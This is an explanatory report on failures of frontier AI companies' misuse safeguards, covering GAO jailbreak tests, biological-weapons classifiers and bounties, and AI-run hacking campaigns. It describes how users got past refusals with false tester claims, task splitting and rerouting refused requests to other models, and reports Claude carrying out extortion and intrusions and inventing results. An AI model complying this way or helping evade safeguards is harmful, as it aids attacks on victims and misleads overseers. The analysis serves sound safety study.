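# How Frontier AI Companies Have Failed to Prevent Misuse of Their Models

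## What misuse safeguards are and how they can fail

Misuse of an AI model means using it to cause harm or to break its provider's usage policy. The companies with the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, use safeguards, which are any measures meant to prevent, detect or stop misuse. Safeguards range from training a model to decline a request to having staff close accounts and call the police. A safeguard failure is a case in which misuse went ahead because a safeguard was missing or inactive, someone got past it, it worked too slowly, or nobody acted on what it found.

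Misuse differs from a model's own misbehaviour in that the harmful aim comes from a person. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* described an attempt at misuse. Someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to help plan an online campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister, which the model refused to do. An example of misbehaviour would be an AI agent (a model that can run commands and operate other software) deleting a database when asked to tidy it up, a result nobody wanted. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the loss of a live database in a single step as a reason to check agents' actions before they run.

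Companies separate misuse from misalignment in their own work. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap puts dangerous use of the company's models under "Safeguards" and harm that models cause autonomously under "Alignment". The remedies can conflict, since a model that did exactly what every user asked would be an ideal tool for misuse.

### How people reach a hosted model

A hosted model runs on computers the company controls, and users exchange text with it without ever holding the model itself. Most safeguards depend on this arrangement, because the company can read the traffic, filter it and cut people off. With an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, the developer keeps only the protections it trained into the model, and others can often remove those. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which retraining on fewer than 100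 examples reversed some methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

People reach hosted models in several ways, and how much the company can see about them depends on which they use. In a chat app such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai (Claude is Anthropic's model), the company runs the whole product and knows which account sent each message. A developer interface, or API, lets another firm's software send requests to the model, using a secret code called an API key so that the company can charge the firm. The person using that software is the firm's customer. Anthropic lets developers choose whether to pass on an ID for each of their users, so it may know whose key was used to send a harmful request without knowing which person wrote it. Coding agents such as Claude Code take a goal, then write and run programs over many steps, often without anyone reading each step.

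The safeguards around a model can also vary depending on whether people use it directly or through a reseller. Anthropic offers its models directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its outside partners run their own screening for images of child sexual abuse.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks a chat app for an email that will trick a company's employees into giving up their passwords, a fraud known as phishing.

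The first layer of safeguards is the usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* explicitly prohibits phishing and applies to app users, developers, cloud customers and people who use other companies' products that include Claude. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, anyone who circumvents the safeguards may lose access. A policy can't stop anyone by itself, but it defines what the people who build and run the other layers should look for.

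Access checks screen people by country, age and sometimes identity before they send any requests. If Anthropic sees signs that a user is under 18, it disables the account until the user proves otherwise. Other checks let approved people use a model with looser safeguards. Anthropic, for example, lets vetted security professionals and life scientists apply for access with adjusted filters. Access checks don't show what an approved person will go on to ask, and people can get around them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an industry body's catalogue of defences against biological misuse, lists stolen identities and software that disguises a user's location as the usual ways to do so.

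Then the model reads the request and may refuse. Developers train models to refuse by showing them examples of good answers and rewarding the answers people prefer. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place, which is why a jailbreak (any input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to deny) can bring the ability out again. The model also has little information beyond the conversation. Companies do hire testers to send fake phishing emails to their staff, and if the user claims to be one of these testers, the model can't check.

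A classifier is a separate automated filter that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks the harmful ones. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several running at once, each for one kind of harm. If one detects possible spam or malware, the system can give the main model extra instructions to steer its answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. Classifiers can flag harmless uses (false positives) or let harmful ones through (false negatives), and at a given level of accuracy, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Anthropic acknowledges false positives in its policy, which tells users that a block is not in itself evidence of a violation. A filter that judges one exchange at a time also has nothing to flag when a user splits a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent.

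Account-level monitoring is meant to catch misuse that a single conversation may not reveal, by looking across many conversations or accounts. One phishing email could be a training exercise, but four hundred that impersonate different banks are very unlikely to be. Anthropic's researchers give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website, which could be routine testing or part of a scheme to defraud advertisers. In their method, a model summarises each interaction and then summarises those summaries so that a human reviewer can see the overall pattern. However, the monitored model may have answered many of the requests before a pattern becomes visible. The company also cannot see what the user does with another company's model.

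If monitoring or a user's complaint reveals suspected misuse, the company can act on the account. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag a conversation and trained staff read it in context. If they find a serious enough offence, they disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to block new ones. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists lesser responses, including warnings and limits on access. A banned user can still try again under another name, and a company can ban the wrong person. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or roughly one in ten of those appealed.

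Referral to the authorities is the last step, and few cases reach it. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations point to an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. It applies the test flexibly, because a user may never mention the target, the means or the timing. The company made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Companies report child sexual abuse separately. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports, most of them after an uploaded image matched a known one. Our phisher fits neither description and would probably only be banned. Even when a user threatens violence, company staff can judge only by the user's words and account data, and don't know whether the user owns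 a gun or has a police record.

### Five kinds of failure

The cases in later sections fall into five kinds, and some belong to more than one.

1. Someone gets past the safeguard. It is running, and a jailbreak, a disguise or a false identity defeats it. Persistent testers have done this to refusals again and again.
2. The safeguard is absent or switched off. It never ran on that product, route or account, so the user needed no skill at all. The gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers was of this kind.
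3. The safeguard judges too narrowly. Each request is acceptable taken alone, and the harm lies in the combination, which the safeguard does not examine.
4. The safeguard detects the misuse too late, after the harm or a good part of it.
5. The safeguard detects the misuse in time and nobody acts, or someone acts too weakly, for instance by closing an account when the case called for the police.

Different kinds of failure need largely different fixes. A better classifier helps against jailbreaks, but not when an access route has no classifier or when nobody reads a warning. Late detection and inaction are easy to confuse from outside because in both cases the company knew about the misuse by the time the story came out. The difference is whether it knew before the harm occurred.

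### The arithmetic of layered defences

Because every safeguard lets some misuse through, companies use several layers of them. Engineers call this defence in depth, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) documents that both Google DeepMind and OpenAI appeal to it. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with slices of Swiss cheese, where a threat gets through only if the holes line up. The layers therefore give less protection the more often they all fail against the same threat.

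Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, and 10,000 such requests arrive. If the misses are independent, so that slipping past one layer makes it no easier to slip past the next, then 1,000 requests pass the first layer, 100 of those pass the second and 10 pass the third:

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

If three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and fail independently, only 0.1% get past all three. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to multiply the miss rates if the layers' failures are independent. But if one disguise fools all three layers, the requests that pass the first also pass the second and third, so close to 10% get through and the extra layers add almost no protection.

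Most real stacks presumably lie somewhere in between. *SAGE* (2026) models these cases by separating out a common cause, a condition under which all the layers may fail together. If 1% of harmful requests carry a disguise that gets past every layer, and three layers each miss 10% of the rest independently, about 1.1% get through, eleven times the 0.1% expected under full independence. Improving the layers can't bring the total below 1% unless at least one of them can detect the disguise. *SAGE* lists shared training data, base models and policies among the reasons layers fail together. Anthropic's classifiers are themselves Claude models, so they probably share some blind spots with the model they guard.

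Yang measured the effect on 560 agent actions that a safeguard ought to block. Two AI models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. A filter made of fixed rules missed 13.4% alone, but together with one of the judges it missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Yang also found that adding a set of rules cut the filter's own miss rate by a fifth but caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had let through. Improving one layer therefore doesn't necessarily make the combined safeguards safer. The test cases were prepared in advance and nobody was adapting to the defences, whereas a determined attacker would look for the cases that every layer misses.

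Attackers can also repeat themselves. At a miss rate of 0.1%, someone who is free to make 1,000 different attempts should expect one success on average, and the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

or 63%. At a miss rate of 10%, ten attempts give about the same odds. Real results from 2025 were in that region: Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time at prompt injection, which means feeding a model inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards. The formula treats every attempt as a fresh draw, which probably flatters the defence, because people learn from each refusal, and a disguise that works once may work many times.

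That calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. If each one instead carries a 1% chance of a ban, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being banned is about 9%, compared with near certainty given unlimited tries. But an attacker who can open new accounts at will needs only about eleven, on average, to succeed once. Account-level monitoring and bans therefore provide protection that no filter can provide alone, but only as long as banned users stay out.

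### Why the public record is skewed

None of these rates can be calculated from published incidents. Most attempts that a safeguard stopped are either unreported or included only in totals. Anthropic publishes its 11.4 million bans without a breakdown by type of misuse, so a user in an unsupported country and an extortion gang can count equally. Rijo similarly complains that OpenAI's referrals to the police came with no baseline for comparison.

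Misuse that nobody detected is missing from the public record. An employee who falls for a phishing email cannot tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which company's model. Most public cases involve misuse that worked for a while, until someone noticed it and chose to disclose it. These cases over-represent careless offenders, harms with an obvious victim, and companies that publish more, since each disclosure adds to a company's count.

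Anthropic deliberately leaves details out of the public version of its roadmap, partly to avoid telling threat actors, the people and groups who try to use its models for harm, too much about its current protections. Safeguards can also make misuse harder to see. The Frontier Model Forum warns that outright refusals may lead malicious users to vary their methods, so it treats monitoring as a possible substitute for refusal in some cases.

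## Refusals and filters that persistent users got past

Investigators who act as the attacker avoid some gaps in the public record because they know every request they made and every answer they got. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, covertly tested the four most used AI platforms this way: Claude, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. Its prompts triggered safeguards on all four platforms, and it got past them on all four in under 12 hours. GAO published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report dated October 16 and released on November 18.

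### The GAO tests

After talking to experts, GAO settled on one scenario in which the user wanted to build a bomb and cause mass casualties, and another in which the user wanted to attack the electrical grid and cause economic harm. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario, so its investigators couldn't pick the scenario they expected each platform to handle worst.

In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) describes how GAO investigators tested four platforms. They used individual subscriber accounts and posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They first tried prewritten prompts from the US standards agency NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, none of which worked on any platform. They then improvised, basing each follow-up on the previous answers, and got past the safeguards on all four. GAO says only that the techniques were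 common. It would have given up on a platform after 24 working hours, but each took less than 12.

The failure of the prepared prompts suggests that a company could test its model against a list of known attacks, get a perfect score, and still release a model that someone can talk into complying within a day. The investigators' skill presumably helped, whatever personas they used, and GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

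Both bomb plans named a specific target in a major city and an exact date and time, which the platforms chose to coincide with public events. The grid plans named specific substations, with one plan relying on a drone and the other on firearms. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) adds that both platforms in the bomb scenario suggested ways to avoid police attention.

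GAO checked the plans with a bomb squad commander and, according to Brinsa, a director at an association of electric companies. Investigators visited suggested locations, found suggested materials on sale and looked up whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities. They built nothing and, for reasons of safety and time, did not verify every step. GAO used "viable" to mean that a person could probably carry out plans made with the information. The term did not cover whether the attack would succeed, which also depends on factors such as the weather and the police.

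The plans had mistakes. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, mentions roads in the wrong place and high walls that would have hidden the targets from view. These errors are only weak reassurance, because an attacker who visited the site, as GAO did, would notice them and could correct them.

One company suspended the covert account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the following day, when the investigators already had what they wanted. GAO could not tell whether a safeguard or a fault caused the deletions.

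OpenAI told GAO that three of the 325 ChatGPT responses it reviewed, under 1%, fell short of its current policy. This is compatible with GAO's findings because OpenAI graded each response separately against its own rules, while GAO asked whether all of a platform's responses together amounted to a plan. Three bad answers may be enough to complete a plan if they supply the steps missing from the acceptable ones. Weapons software built over many sessions raises the same problem. A company that reported only its refusal rate would make this test look like a success.

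### What four tests can establish

GAO ran one test per platform and did not publish which platform produced which result. Nobody can use the report to rank the companies, or to say how Claude, for example, would have done in the scenario it wasn't assigned. Four successes out of four also leave a lot of room for the underlying rate. If the platforms were equally hard to get past and investigators succeeded only 47% of the time, they would still win all four tests about one time in twenty:

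$$0.47^4 \approx 0.05$$

The result rules out refusals that nearly always hold against a persistent tester, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards fail half the time or every time.

The four tests also provide little evidence of uplift, meaning how much more harm a person can do with the model than without it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the information was not new, but credits the platforms with assembling it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. That is plausible, but measuring the difference would require a second group of people planning the same attacks with a search engine, which the tests did not include.

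The companies responded mildly to GAO's findings. Anthropic said it could not verify them, but did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains", and SpaceXAI said it was working on safety with each release. According to ABC News, all four told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. That may well be true, but checking it would require running the same tests on the newer models, with investigators again free to improvise.

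GAO had reason to expect this. In December 2025, the month it began the audit, its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) described every current generative AI system as open to misuse even with safeguards in place.

### Measuring safeguards in expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures how many hours experts need to get past a model's safeguards. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful questions in a field, so an attacker doesn't have to start again with each question. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. For biological misuse, however, the expert time needed to find one rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart.

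That roughly fortyfold increase is evidence that safeguards can improve quickly when a company works on them. Still, someone with the right skills could find a universal jailbreak in seven hours, which is less than a working day. Only the first person to find one has to do that work, because others can copy it until the company notices and fixes the flaw. The extra hours do give account-level monitoring more time to catch people searching for one.

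These tests also help the companies. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both gave models to American and British government researchers, who found previously unknown weaknesses and attack techniques. GAO's investigators succeeded with common techniques, so the companies need to fix known weaknesses as well as find new ones.

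### Filters against biological weapons

During 2025 the leading companies stopped relying mainly on refusals in biology. Anthropic published its design for filters called Constitutional Classifiers early that year and deployed filters of this kind in May with Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. OpenAI took a similar step in July with ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as highly capable in biology.

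Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company builds such a classifier. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to allow and which to block. They develop training examples from the rules, train a smaller AI system on those examples, and test whether it triggers when it should. The filter reads answers as well as requests, so it may catch a disguised request when the answer reveals what the request concealed. It is also easier to update than the main model, because the company can rewrite the rules and retrain only the filter.

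To find holes, companies run bug bounties, in which they pay outsiders for successful attacks. Anthropic first invited people to attack a prototype, and 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total without finding a universal jailbreak. But the prototype also refused so many harmless questions that it was impractical to deploy. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a more usable version to the public for a week. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The comparison is rough because the two exercises differed in more than the filter, but one would expect more attacks to succeed when a company relaxes a filter to make it usable.

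Anthropic ran further bounties against its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11, 2026. It then compared the results with those of an automated system that searches for attacks without a human tester. The comparison covered eight bounty questions for each of three generations of deployed classifiers, or 24 question-classifier pairs. Anthropic found that the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. The system needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

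If an automated system can beat the best human entry on nearly every question within two days, a bounty that ends without a successful attack is weak evidence that a filter is sound. The participants may have missed its flaws. Anthropic can now attack each new classifier before release and fix the flaws it finds, faster than any bounty allows. Outsiders could build similar systems, but they would have to run them through accounts that Anthropic can monitor and ban.

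The 24 comparisons rank the answers without measuring how dangerous they were, so a winner may be only the best of several poor attacks. Anthropic judged the automated findings "more substantial in aggregate" than those of the bounties and plans to publish more. Until it does, readers can conclude that the automated system is a better attacker than the people who entered, but they can't tell how often either extracted something that would help to make a weapon. Tests of this kind also can't help when the classifiers aren't running, as happened on some of Anthropic's access routes.

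### Five biological research cases

Users with something to hide may just be trying to get their work done, unlike bounty hunters, who know they are attacking a filter. Anthropic described five such cases in its September 2026 threat report, an account of misuse the company says it found and stopped. All five involved working scientists, or services that catered to them, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. They broke its rules by getting around its ban on use from certain countries, but it is much harder to say whether their use was dangerous.

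In the first case, in May 2026, a classifier initially blocked a request for help with a grant application to study chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research, which means altering an organism to give it new or stronger properties, in this case the ability to spread and to evade the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians, but the work would take place at a military research institute.

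Anthropic investigated even though the classifier had blocked every exchange linked to the application. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. The platform's developers knew that the filters annoyed their customers, and had set it up to send a competitor's model any request that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the other companies and government authorities, but the operator returned within days.

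Claude later wrote much of the code that the platform used to steer biology questions towards more permissive models, because the developer presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. The classifier had stopped Claude from drafting the proposal for the chikungunya research, but the research went ahead anyway, and Claude helped edit later write-ups of it.

In the second case, also discovered in May, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on avian influenza. The experiments would introduce mutations associated with adaptation to mammals and airborne spread. These viruses do not yet spread efficiently between people, but roughly half of confirmed human cases have been fatal, so a strain that did would be extremely dangerous. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, so all the exchanges took place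 on two weak ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic counts this as evidence that its safeguards limit the damage, and that is partly right. Neither model can do biology research at an expert's level, and the company estimates that the researcher gained much less than a stronger model would have provided. But it calls the help "primarily clerical" while counting study ideation and design as part of it, which most scientists would not regard as clerical. The reassurance also won't last long, because it depends on the models without strong filters staying weak, both at Anthropic and at its competitors, and today's weak models are considerably better than those of two years ago.

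In the third case, a reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5, a strong model, to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design, dosing and statistics. The application was about how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, disable the immune system, and it proposed weakening a virus by removing one of its genes. Someone who knows which gene to remove also knows which gene to keep or strengthen, but the classifier allowed the work because it was dual-use and its stated aim was to weaken the virus.

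The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher built an atlas of venom molecules and a system for generating improved versions, explicitly to find painkillers and other drugs. Some of the molecules acted on targets involved in paralysis. A second researcher redesigned various toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in the quarterly progress reports they wrote together. The classifier hardly interfered with either researcher. Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, and these were experts working on new compounds.

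That explanation is partly fair, because a filter that lets through what its makers chose to allow has not malfunctioned. But they made that choice when the models were too weak to help experts much. Anthropic says that tests clearly put Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer say this of its current models. The filter's scope made sense for the older models but became too narrow as models improved.

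Anthropic banned the accounts in the toxin cases on the grounds of its country restrictions. The published account gives no reason to think that anyone would have stopped the same researchers in a supported country, or that anyone should have. Much of this work could lead to medicines. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity connected with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

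Anthropic concludes that its classifiers "robustly guard" the areas they cover, but two cases can't support such a general claim, particularly since investigators choose their cases from the ones they detected. The five cases together are better evidence for Anthropic's other conclusion, that a classifier can't be the only safeguard in a field where the same request may come from a vaccine developer or a weapons programme.

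### The price of blocking more

Anthropic tried widening the filter with Claude Fable 5, the model it released to the public in June 2026. The company's tests indicated that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give a malicious user significant uplift, so it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. When the filter triggered, the system passed the question to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

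Many of the people the filter affected were studying biology or trying to understand a lab result or a symptom, and had no connection with dangerous research. Anthropic had expected this, but chose to release the model rather than hold the whole thing back for weeks or months while it refined the filter. That was clearly better for someone using Fable 5 to write software, but it left biologists with a weaker model for most of their questions.

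On August 7 Anthropic announced a narrower filter. It had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology questions fell back to the weaker model. Some harmless questions still trigger the filter because, as a safety margin, it covers content that is very probably benign but close to what the rules prohibit. The filter still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design on Fable 5 as dual-use subjects, and Anthropic says the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

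False positives pile up quickly because nearly all biology questions are harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that users ask a million biology questions, and ten come from people trying to make a weapon. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones will stop nine harmful questions and about 10,000 harmless ones. Cutting the wrong blocks by 85% leaves 1,500. If the narrower filter catches eight harmful questions instead of nine, 8,500 more harmless questions get answered, along with one more dangerous one. Whether that is a good trade depends almost entirely on what the dangerous answer makes possible. The trade would be easy to accept for most kinds of misuse, but if the answer could help someone make a pathogen capable of starting a pandemic, one could reasonably refuse it even if far more harmless questions were blocked.

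Anthropic's 85% figure measures the drop in interruptions. The company gives no figure for harmful requests, saying only that it verified the new filter would "still generally trigger" on them. Without the filter's miss rate before and after the change, outsiders can't tell whether narrowing it weakened protection. It may not have, since a classifier that gets better at distinguishing harmful questions from harmless ones can miss fewer of the former while blocking fewer of the latter.

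The fallback sends blocked virology questions to Opus 5, the same model that drafted the orthopoxvirus application in about an hour. Opus 5 has classifiers too, and Anthropic considers it much less dangerous than Fable 5 in this field. But users with dual-use questions still get help from a model that can design a study from start to finish. The protection depends on the difference in ability between the two models, which will need to be reassessed each time Anthropic releases a new one.

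Anthropic's solution is to assess the person as well as the question, through schemes like its Life Sciences Verification Program, which adjusts the filters for vetted researchers. The company now regards such programmes as the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. Legitimate researchers would avoid most of the problems that strict filters cause them, but safety would depend more on the identity check. Proof of profession alone might well have let in the scientists in the September cases, since they had real expertise and the influenza researcher appeared to work in a credible institution. To keep them out, a check would have to look at where they worked and who was paying for the research, and some of them had made an effort to hide this information.

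## Hacking campaigns run with AI coding agents

A filter against biological weapons can look for a fairly short list of dangerous subjects, but no such list exists for hacking, because companies pay security firms to do what criminals do. In a penetration test, a firm breaks into a client's network, with permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. The tester looks for exposed machines, tries weak passwords, moves from one computer to the next and sees what data is within reach. A thief takes the same steps, often with the same free software. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) warns that finding such tools on a network isn't in itself a sign of a break-in. The difference is that the tester has the client's permission, which the model can't check here or in the phishing example.

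One instruction to a coding agent can lead to thousands of commands, many of which a network administrator might run for routine work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter randomly flags 0.1% of a legitimate tester's steps and 0.3% of a thief's. If the company stopped every job at the first flag, fewer than 1% of testers would finish a 5,000-step job. Counting flags works much better. Over the whole job, a tester would collect about five and a thief about fifteen, so suspending anyone with ten or more would catch 93% of thieves and only 3% of testers. But after 500 steps, the expected counts are 0.5 and 1.5, which are too close to tell the two apart. The monitor therefore has to let the thief keep stealing for a while before it can identify them.

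### The extortion of 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who, within a month, used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, helped during live break-ins and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. The criminal, whom Anthropic labelled GTG-2002, stole social security numbers, bank details, patient records and documents covered by American arms export controls.

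This gang threatened to publish its victims' files, whereas many extortion gangs lock them. Claude read the stolen financial data to work out how much each victim could pay, then wrote ransom notes that appeared when the victim's computers started up. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin, and were occasionally higher.

In a file of standing instructions that Claude Code consults as it works, the criminal claimed to be an authorised security tester working under official support contracts. That may explain why Claude agreed to scan networks and collect passwords, but security testing doesn't justify a ransom note threatening to sell a victim's donor list. Anthropic doesn't explain why Claude didn't refuse once the requests had become plainly criminal, or why no classifier stopped the work.

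Anthropic does not say what percentage of the work Claude did. Claude made tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take, but the company later wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop". Anthropic says it discovered the operation in June 2025 but does not say what led it to the criminal. It banned the accounts, started building a classifier for this type of activity, added another detection method and shared technical details with its partners.

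### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger campaign whose operators had used much the same excuse. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was taking part in defensive testing. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group's roughly 30 targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins.

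The operators had built software that divided an attack into small technical tasks and gave each of several copies of Claude only its own part. Each task looked legitimate on its own. People chose the targets and, at set points, approved the break-in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what data to take.

According to Anthropic, the "sustained nature" of the attack eventually triggered detection. A monitor that counts flags would work in roughly this way. The company spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It doesn't say how long the campaign had been running before it was detected. Afterwards, the company improved its classifiers for hacking and began work on systems to detect autonomous attacks early.

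### The dispute over the model's share

Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the large amount of data going in compared with the text coming out, and on the volume and pattern of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. A person can't type commands that fast, so the work was clearly automated.

Anthropic's estimate that humans contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort is harder to defend, because the percentage depends on what one counts. In one example Anthropic gives, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, while the human spent five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, the human share in these examples is roughly 1% to 14%. It would be far higher if one counted the decisions that mattered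 most, such as whom to attack and what to steal.

Outside researchers soon questioned the figure, as Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported. Some argued that agents still needed human input for multi-step tasks and were little better at automating attacks than decades-old hacking tools. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* quotes one of them, Kevin Beaumont, saying the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". It also notes that China's foreign ministry denied that the country supports hacking.

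Others complained that they had no evidence to check. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs. SC Media pointed out that disclosures of state espionage usually come with statements from victims, government involvement and analysis by independent researchers. Anthropic also published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders can use to look for the same attackers. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) says this is why independent researchers disputed the account.

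Anthropic's own findings support part of the criticism. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, such as by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check what it told them. The need for this checking is hard to reconcile with the company's description of an attack "largely executed without human intervention".

The critics were right that evidence was missing, and nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the number of break-ins. But they mostly doubted how independently Claude acted and how novel the attack was. Even if Claude did only half the work, Anthropic's safeguards still failed. The company had little reason to invent that failure, even if it had some interest in making its model look powerful. The argument that agents can't carry out an attack with many steps also soon became outdated. The next large case left a record that outsiders could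 examine.

### Break-ins that outside firms found first

In February 2026 the Israeli startup Gambit Security reported that someone had used Claude to break into several Mexican government agencies. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports the theft of 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Gambit first said the activity had begun in December and lasted about a month. According to later accounts, it continued until mid-February and affected nine agencies. Check Point Research attributes the break-ins to a single operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group.

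Gambit found the evidence, including long conversations with Claude, in a publicly accessible place while looking for signs of active hackers online. The attacker had claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty. Claude objected when told to delete logs, replying that "instructions about deleting logs and hiding history are red flags". The attacker then stopped discussing this and supplied a detailed plan, after which Claude ran thousands of commands on government networks.

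Claude had correctly identified the main reason for suspicion, and Anthropic's representative told Claims Journal that the model continued to refuse occasionally as the campaign got under way. Evidently these refusals didn't lead anyone to stop the attacker in time. This was the third campaign in 2025 to begin with a claim of authorised testing, and it started weeks after Anthropic had announced better classifiers in response to the second. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts. It said a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, included probes (checks on the model's internal activity) that could disrupt such misuse.

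The attacker also used ChatGPT. Gambit said ChatGPT advised the attacker on how to move through networks and how likely detection was, while OpenAI said its models had refused the attempts that broke its policies. Both could be true if ChatGPT refused the blatant requests and answered the rest. *AI in the Breach*, an analysis by the industrial security firm Dragos, found that OpenAI's models had processed the collected data and written structured reports in Spanish.

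Dragos examined more than 350 files from the part of the attack directed at a water utility in the Monterrey area, most of them malicious AI-written scripts. It concluded that Claude was the "primary technical executor". Claude wrote one 17,000-line program and kept revising it during the intrusion. Without being told, Claude also identified one server as a route towards the utility's industrial control systems, and tried many likely passwords on it. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the control systems.

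According to Dragos, the techniques were well known, and the AI's contribution was to cut days or weeks of programming to hours. That agrees with Beaumont's remark about GTG-1002. The size of the theft remains in dispute. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, the state of Jalisco denied a breach, and SC Media reported that the tax authority had also dismissed the claim. Dragos's work independently supports the account of what happened at the water utility, but it can't establish what happened at the tax authority.

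Amazon found another campaign, in which a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group after money, got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. The firewalls had weak passwords and login pages open to the internet. Amazon judged the attacker's own skill to be low to medium. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write tools and plan attacks, but failed against most targets with basic defences and moved on to easier ones.

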